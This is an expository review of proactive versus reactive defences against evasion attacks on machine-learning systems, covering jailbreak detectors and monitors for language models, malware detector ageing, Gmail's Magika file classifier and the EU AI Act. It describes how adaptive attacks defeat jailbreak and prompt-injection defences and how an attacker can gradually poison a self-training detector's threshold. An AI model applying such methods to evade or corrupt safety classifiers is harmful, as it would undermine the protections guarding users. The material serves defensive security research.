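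The self-trained detector missed most attacks of kinds absent from its training data. It caught only 14% of the harmful attacks generated by GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier, and 10% of those generated by AutoDAN, another automated method. If a detector labels an attack as harmless, self-training uses that wrong label to train the next detector.

Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor to find new attacks by testing what prompts do. When a reply seems harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carried, then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the new replies cover at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the harmful GCG attacks and 51% of the harmful AutoDAN attacks, with a false positive rate of about 1% on normal traffic.

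The monitor acts only after a model has given a harmful reply, so it cannot prevent the first success. It is useful because it shortens the time a defender takes to notice and label a new attack. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could add what it finds to the detector's training set.

### How malware detectors age

Malware research has a longer record. For *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. A perfect detector scores 1.

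Many earlier studies mixed apps from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, so the detectors learned from malware that appeared after some of the test apps. Drebin, a linear detector, scored 0.91 when tested this way, but only 0.58 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid, which examines how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. An extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024), used apps from 2014 to 2018 and found a similar fall for Drebin, from 0.85 to 0.47.

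A more complex model does not reliably help. In the 2018 study, a deep network with the same input features as Drebin aged better, scoring 0.64 over the two years, but in the extended study a deep version of Drebin scored only 0.36.

Pendlebury and colleagues then measured how much monthly retraining could recover. They compared labelling every new app with labelling only the apps whose classification was least certain, a method called active learning. The table also shows how long the labelling would take at 80 apps a day, which Miller and colleagues estimated to be an average company's capacity.

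| Apps labelled over two years | Days of work | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 45 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 225 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the improvement from labelling all of them, and labelling 5% gave about 85%. But even with full retraining, neither detector regained its score in the mixed test. Some malware each month is new, and a detector that learns from last month's attacks has not been trained on it.

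Large app stores receive far more new apps than they can review. *DRMD* (2025) cites an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. A team that can label 80 a day would cover 0.8% of them, slightly less than the smallest amount of retraining in the table.

These results probably overstate what a defender could achieve, because they assume that correct labels are available at once. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and those verdicts take about a year to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues avoided the problem by using older apps. A company that retrains every month has to either use early verdicts, some of which will be wrong, or wait and remain exposed to new attacks in the meantime.

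A defender can also quarantine uncertain apps until someone has inspected them. This raised Drebin's score to 0.717 without any retraining, but left 10,283 apps in quarantine. It lowered MaMaDroid's score to 0.280 while quarantining 3,595. For the related problem of detecting that a model is ageing, *Transcending Transcend* (2020) develops a statistical method that aims to warn the defender while the model's accuracy is still acceptable.

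Recent studies suggest that the problem persists. *Moirae* (2026) reports that one detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 had an accuracy of 92.46% on apps from 2017 and 61.50% on those from 2021. *CITADEL* (2025) reports that a leading active-learning detector had an F1 score of 92.4% on a data set covering seven years but only 43% on one covering twelve. Both papers propose rival methods, which creates an incentive to show older detectors at their weakest, and the two data sets in the *CITADEL* comparison may differ in more than time span. *McNdroid* (2026), which introduces a test set covering twelve years, also finds that long-term change degrades detectors and challenges the methods meant to adapt them.

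Evasion causes only part of this ageing. Legitimate apps also change as developers add features and Android develops. The figures measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated, but not how much of the decline is due to attackers trying to fool it.

### Corrupted retraining data

A defender who learns from incoming data lets attackers influence what the model learns, as in Nelson and colleagues' attack on spam filters, described at the start.

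Self-training also lets an attacker weaken a detector without controlling the labels. Suppose a detector gives each input a score and blocks anything above the midpoint between the average harmless score and the average harmful one. It has 100 harmless examples averaging 0 and a set of harmful ones averaging 10, so the threshold is 5. An attacker submits 100 inputs that score 4.9. The detector labels them harmless and retrains, which raises the harmless average to 2.45 and the threshold to about 6.2. Another 100 inputs just below the new threshold raise it to about 6.8. An attack scoring 6.5, which the original detector would have blocked, now gets through.

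Legitimate traffic would dilute this effect, so the attacker would need to supply a sizeable share of the new data. But the example shows why Piet and colleagues' success with self-training may not extend to attackers who know about it. Self-training works when attacks change slowly enough for the detector to follow, and a patient attacker can imitate that gradual change.

Active learning has a different weakness. It sends human reviewers the inputs that the detector classifies with least confidence, and an attacker can create such inputs. If reviewers can handle 80 apps a day, an attacker could delay their review of real malware by submitting 80 borderline but harmless apps.

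Generating variants can also magnify the effect of one bad example. An attacker might wrap a harmful request in phrases that nurses or chemistry teachers use, and let the defender catch it. If the defender generates 1,000 variants that keep those phrases, the updated guard may start refusing nurses and teachers. Training on harmless requests as well reduces the risk, but only if they include enough requests from the people affected.

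Barth and colleagues' theorem holds for any sequence of attacks, including feints meant to draw the defender's budget to the wrong place, because the attacker has to pay for each feint. It does not cover false observations, since the defender in the model always learns which steps the attacker used.

A defender can limit these risks by capping how much data any one account contributes and having people check a random sample of the detector's labels. The defender can also keep a trusted test set separate from incoming data, and return to the previous model if the new one does worse on it. The test set needs recent attacks as well as harmless inputs, or the defender will not see that the threshold has moved. These checks take time, so they also lengthen the exposure window.

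## How the proactive and reactive strategies compare

A defender with limited staff and computing power has to divide them between anticipating attacks and responding to them. Anticipation makes sense if the defender can describe attacks in advance, if preparing for those attacks also helps against others, if the protection still works against an attacker who knows about it, and if an attacker's first success does serious harm. Response makes sense if the defender notices attacks and can counter them quickly, if attackers reuse the same attack, and if people can recover from the harm done in the meantime.

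### Describing attacks in advance

A defender can model an attacker nobody has met by giving it a goal and a cost. Colbaugh and Glass (2011), in *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats*, set out to measure how predictable the race between attackers and defenders of computer networks is, and to prepare defences with synthetic attacks. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe a later spam filter by the same pair, which chooses its weights w to solve

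min over w of max over a of [ −α‖a‖³ + β‖w‖³ + Σ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + a)) ].

The imagined spammer shifts the messages' features by a to maximise the filter's loss, but incurs a penalty of α‖a‖³ for moving far from existing messages. The term β‖w‖³ discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The filter beat naive Bayes, a standard method of spam filtering.

Real spammers may behave differently from a defender's model of them. To test this, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen asked people to get ten spam messages past a filter in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. A filter trained on a synthetic model of a human evader withstood their attempts much better than an ordinary filter. The people were also far less effective than automated attacks, so a defender who tests only with automated attacks may overestimate the danger from ordinary spammers.

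The accuracy of the simulated attacks can matter a great deal. In the PDF malware study by Tong and colleagues, one detector withstood 16% of evasion attempts by EvadeML, a program that produces working malicious files. Training on simplified attacks, which changed the detector's input features directly, raised this to 62%. Training on EvadeML's own files raised it to 96%, although that detector had the advantage of being tested against the attack it had trained on.

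Biggio and colleagues advocate anticipating attacks, but they concede that nobody can predict how many or what kinds of attacks a classifier will face, so they recommend simulating a range of plausible ones. A defender can also start from what the attacker cannot change, as Tong and colleagues did with features that malware needs to work. This approach suits malware better than language models, because an attacker can write almost anything to a language model.

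### Attacks nobody simulated

Earlier results showed that adversarial training often fails to protect image classifiers against kinds of attack absent from training. It can also fail when a familiar attack makes larger changes than it did in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify the types of attached files. They trained versions of it on attacks that changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of a file. Each version resisted small changes, but attacks that exceeded its training limit soon succeeded almost every time. Raising the limit also reduced accuracy on normal files, from 99% with no adversarial training to 97% at 10 bytes and below 90% at 15.

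One argument for adversarial training is that it still forces an attacker to make larger changes. This helps if larger changes make the attack harder, as with an image, where people may notice them. It helps much less with malware, since an attacker can add any number of bytes to a comment in a file without affecting what the file does.

Training a defence on known attacks prepares it better for new kinds when it looks for something every attack must contain. For example, an improved version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers stopped most jailbreaks of kinds it had not been trained on. An attacker can disguise a request for weapons instructions in many ways, but the reply still has to convey the instructions, and the classifiers check the reply as well as the request.

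### Attackers who know the defence

In 2017, hardly any defences against adversarial examples had been tested by their inventors with adaptive attacks. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether defences tested this way were robust. They chose thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate a range of ideas, and attacked each under the threat model its inventors had used.

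The attacks got past all thirteen defences. Most of the defences gave no more protection than the same model had without them. The attacks needed no new techniques, because the main problem was in the original tests. Inventors often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. The table gives three examples, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

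| Defence | Flaw in the original test | Robust accuracy in the original test | Robust accuracy in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference: blends the input with other images and averages the model's outputs | Averaged the results of several failed attacks | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training: drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | Ignored the randomness when computing each gradient | 50% | 32% |
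| One adversarially trained detector per class: rejects the image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score | Tried to fool more detectors than necessary | 30% | 11% |

Without Mixup Inference, the underlying model scored 42.5%, so almost all of the defence's apparent benefit disappeared. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same network over 40% robust accuracy. The attack used to train ME-Net was probably too weak to find the worst inputs, a problem that also affected thermometer encoding.

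Tramèr and colleagues had expected the class detectors to withstand attack, because the method was simple and its inventors had tested it carefully. However, an attacker who wants a cat to be classified as a dog needs to fool only the classifier and the dog detector. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the detectors except the one for cats, which wasted part of its limited budget. The new attack chose one target class at a time and concentrated on that class's detector.

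Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the ideas behind these defences may still improve robustness, and they found that the classifier inside ME-Net had become moderately robust from its unusual training. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that a defence can pass an adaptive test designed by its inventors and still fail against other people's attacks.

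Language models have followed the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past all twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences they tested, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### How much a secret model helps

Such tests may give the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have. The study of Magika measured how much protection a defender gains by keeping that knowledge secret.

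Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika, which helps identify the type, reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. If an attacker makes Magika misclassify a PDF, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that is not designed for PDFs.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so anyone could mount a white-box attack. The attack was easy to foresee, because Magika's developers had said it was not built to withstand adversarial examples. The researchers changed only bytes that a file does not need, such as those in comments. Across seven common formats, changing up to 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, though they had to remove its ".pdf" extension first because Gmail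 also uses extensions to route files.

The simplest remedy was to retrain Magika from a different random starting point and keep the new parameters secret. With 10 bytes changed, an attack developed on one substitute model then succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attack with full access to the model. But an attacker can train more substitutes and search for changes that work against all of them. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate approached that of an attack with full access.

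Hiding which parts of the file the model reads gave similar results. It made attacks harder at first, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attackers could also work out which parts the service was reading by sending it test files, and then they needed fewer substitutes.

A stronger version of the defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would hide too much of the file's structure and reduce the model's accuracy. Each key produces different input, so an attacker can't easily train a close substitute. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues report that even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in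 Gmail.

An attacker who obtains the key and the model's parameters can still get past the defence, as can one who sends the service enough queries. Changing many bytes can fool the model even if the attacker picks them at random. The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, because a malware author can change more if necessary.

Even knowing whether a model has a defence can help an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues developed nine kinds of attack on substitute models and tried them on other image classifiers, using 181 models in all. On CIFAR-10, attacks on undefended models reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more, on average, when the substitute was undefended than when it was defended. Against defended models, using a defended substitute helped by only about 5 points. In these tests, knowing that a model had no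 defence therefore helped the attacker much more than knowing that it had one.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile without being fully robust. They aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's security. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly says that imperfect detectors can be useful, since they can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

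Hardening a system deters more attackers when the defender can also respond quickly. Suppose an attack takes 20 units of effort to develop and earns 2 units a day until the defender blocks it. If that takes 30 days, the attacker earns 60 and makes a profit of 40. Hardening the system so that the attack takes 50 units to develop only reduces the profit to 10. If the defender can also block the attack in 10 days, the attacker earns 20 and loses 30 overall.

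The calculation applies only to attackers who care about the cost. A government may be willing to pay almost anything to break into one system. An attacker can also sell or publish a working attack, so others can use it without repeating the effort. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red could reduce the cost further. Raising the cost of an attack therefore protects better against ordinary fraud and spam than against a determined attacker with a valuable target.

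### The harm done by a first success

If a prompt injection makes an email agent send someone's passport number to a stranger, retraining the agent afterwards cannot undo the disclosure. Only a defence already in place could have prevented it.

The case for anticipating attacks is strongest where a single success can do lasting damage, such as when an agent can send private data, make payments or delete files. Many other attacks do much less damage the first time they succeed. A single spam message wastes a few seconds, and Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers on the reasoning that one leaked answer is far less dangerous than a method that unlocks many.

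Hospitals provide some indirect evidence, since a leak of patient records is also hard to undo. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, summarises a study of 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Security investments made in advance were associated with fewer failures and were more cost-effective than those made in response to breaches. However, hospitals that invest early may also be better run in other ways, and the study concerns data security in general, not evasion attacks.

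### Noticing attacks

Biggio and Roli accept that reactive strategies may be more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones in some applications. But a defender can respond only to attacks that someone notices, and attackers try to avoid attention. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services, study the results and revise the code until nothing detects it. The finished malware may then reach its first victims undetected.

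A second detector that checks for something else may still detect an attack that evades the classifier. A drift detector, for example, flags programs that differ from the classifier's training data, so an attacker has to evade both. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes attacks that worked on a malware classifier but did not work well on the drift detector. But drift detectors also use machine learning, and attackers can target them too.

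Hardening a classifier can make successful attacks harder to notice. Sethi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial data set with two features. A strict classifier accepts only inputs very close to the legitimate examples, so the few attacks that get through look almost exactly like legitimate inputs. The defender then has trouble finding them or training a new classifier to separate them. A classifier that uses fewer features is easier to evade, but an attacker who gets past it learns less about what legitimate inputs look like, so the defender can more easily recognise the attack afterwards. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding the importance of some features to make attacks easier to recognise.

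Slower detection can cancel the benefit of hardening. In the earlier calculation, a system that took 20 days to break and 5 to repair was exposed for 20% of the time. If hardening doubles both times, exposure stays at 20%. But deliberately making the classifier easier to evade would be a poor choice where the first successful evasion is very harmful.

### Fixing attacks quickly

Retraining can be quick, but the defender first needs correctly labelled examples. *Trident* notes that retraining on newly labelled malware is effective but that expert labelling is slow and expensive.

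Defenders can avoid unnecessary retraining by waiting until a drift detector finds a change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared this policy with never retraining and with retraining at fixed intervals, in 400 experiments. Retraining after detected drift was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than the fixed schedule. This policy saves computation, but the defender still has to label the new malware.

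A defender may need very little data to counter jailbreaks. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, one example of each attack strategy was enough to generate useful training material. But some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly. Retraining alone gave Magika limited protection, so Google had to change how the model receives its input.

### Attacks that return

A fix is more useful if attackers would otherwise keep reusing the same attack. Most of the jailbreak attempts that Piet and colleagues studied reused published jailbreaks, so a defence that learns to recognise one jailbreak could stop many later attempts.

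An attacker can instead vary the attack each time. Malware authors already encrypt or rewrite their programs so that copies look different, and a trained attacker such as GPT-Red can write a new prompt injection for each target. Blocking exact copies would do little against these attacks. Retraining on variants can help, as it did in Peng and colleagues' tests, because attacks worded differently may use the same strategy.

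### Recovering from the harm

Finally, a reactive strategy requires that people can recover from the attacks that succeed before the fix. This requirement contradicts the claim that the first successful attack does serious harm, so evidence for one counts against the other. Barth and colleagues' theorem and the case for rapid response both rely on the assumption that no single attack is ruinous.

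A company may be able to reduce the damage from an attack by making actions reversible, for example by delaying large payments for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. These measures make a reactive strategy safer without improving the model. They do little against leaks, because the company cannot take back information that someone has already received.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, for example, that twelve new types of attack appear in a year, and each one that gets through does 1 unit of damage a day until the defender fixes it. A company that concentrates on response blocks none in advance but fixes each in 10 days. A company that concentrates on preparation blocks half in advance but takes 30 days to fix each of the others because it has spent less on monitoring. A company that does both blocks half and fixes each of the others in 10 days.

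The table gives each company's yearly loss, first with only the daily cost and then with an extra 100 units of lasting harm the first time each attack succeeds.

| Strategy | Attacks that get through | Days to fix each | Loss from daily costs | Loss including lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response alone | 12 | 10 | 120 | 1,320 |
| Preparation alone | 6 | 30 | 180 | 780 |
| Both | 6 | 10 | 60 | 660 |

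Response alone does better than preparation alone when the only losses are daily ones. The order reverses once each first success also does more than 10 units of lasting harm, because a quick fix doesn't undo damage already done. At exactly 10 units, both strategies lose 240.

The result also depends on what share of attacks the preparation blocks. If attackers adapt and it stops only a tenth of attacks, preparation alone loses about 1,404 units in the case with lasting harm, which is more than response alone loses. Preparation has to block at least 15% of attacks to do better than response alone. A defender who overestimates robust accuracy could therefore choose the wrong strategy.

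Doing both gives the lowest loss in the table, but this assumes that preparation does not slow the response. If hardening makes attacks harder to notice, as Sethi and colleagues warn, fixes might take 20 days. The loss from daily costs would then be 120, the same as for response alone. The example also leaves out the costs of the defences themselves, including computation, labelling and false alarms, which add up for a company that does both.

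### Tests of both strategies on the same system

Few studies test both strategies on the same system. The closest comparisons come from malware detection, and they combine adversarial training with retraining on new malware, some of which is new for reasons unrelated to evading the detector.

*REPLICANT* (2026) tested detectors over three years. Adversarial training protected them against evasion and active learning kept them accurate as software changed, but neither method did both. A white-box attack had a success rate of 0.1% against the adversarially trained detector. Adding ordinary active learning to that detector improved its accuracy over time but raised the attack's success rate to 19.4%, probably because retraining on new programs without attacked versions undid much of the earlier hardening.

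The researchers then included both normal and attacked programs in each round of retraining. The white-box attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time, and the detector's F1 score over the three years was 49.0 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for active learning alone. This is good evidence that a defender should keep simulating attacks after launch. However, the attacks were not adapted to the updated detectors, so a real attacker who did adapt might do better.

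*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied a detector that adapts to changes in malware by aligning older, labelled samples with newer ones, few of which are labelled. In one family of defences for this detector, adversarial training worked well only if it included the older samples. Training on attacked copies of both old and new samples cut PGD's success rate from 28.6% to as little as 3.2%.

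Neither study shows how a company should divide a fixed budget between proactive and reactive defences. Testing that would require giving two teams the same resources, one to anticipate attacks and one to respond to them, and having the same adaptive attackers work against both for months. The hospital study comes closer to comparing costs, but it is not about evasion.

### Combined practice and the EU AI Act

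A defender can use the same simulated attacks for both strategies. Before launch, the defender simulates attacks and hardens the system against them. After launch, the defender watches for successful attacks, generates variants of any that appear, and retrains the system on those together with the earlier simulated attacks. OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Atlas combines the two strategies.

Each update also requires a new test. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, when a defender changes a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack has to account for the change. Earlier results may not apply to the updated model, especially since retraining can weaken its existing protection. Biggio, Corona and colleagues expect proactively designed classifiers to need less frequent human intervention, which would also mean less frequent retesting.

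The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes elements of both strategies in its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 15(5), these systems must be resilient against unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The attacks covered include adversarial examples and model evasion, along with data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

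Preventing attacks requires work before they happen, while responding to and resolving them requires work afterwards. The article does not require adversarial training or any other specific defence, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum time for a fix. Measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider whose system could do irreversible harm would have a weak case for relying on quick repairs alone.

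A legal duty may not produce the same results as voluntary effort. The full hospital study, *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), found that proactive investments improved security less when they resulted from external pressure. Hospitals that bought protection mainly to satisfy a regulator may have chosen whatever met the rule. AI providers could do the same if they treat a single robustness test before launch as enough.
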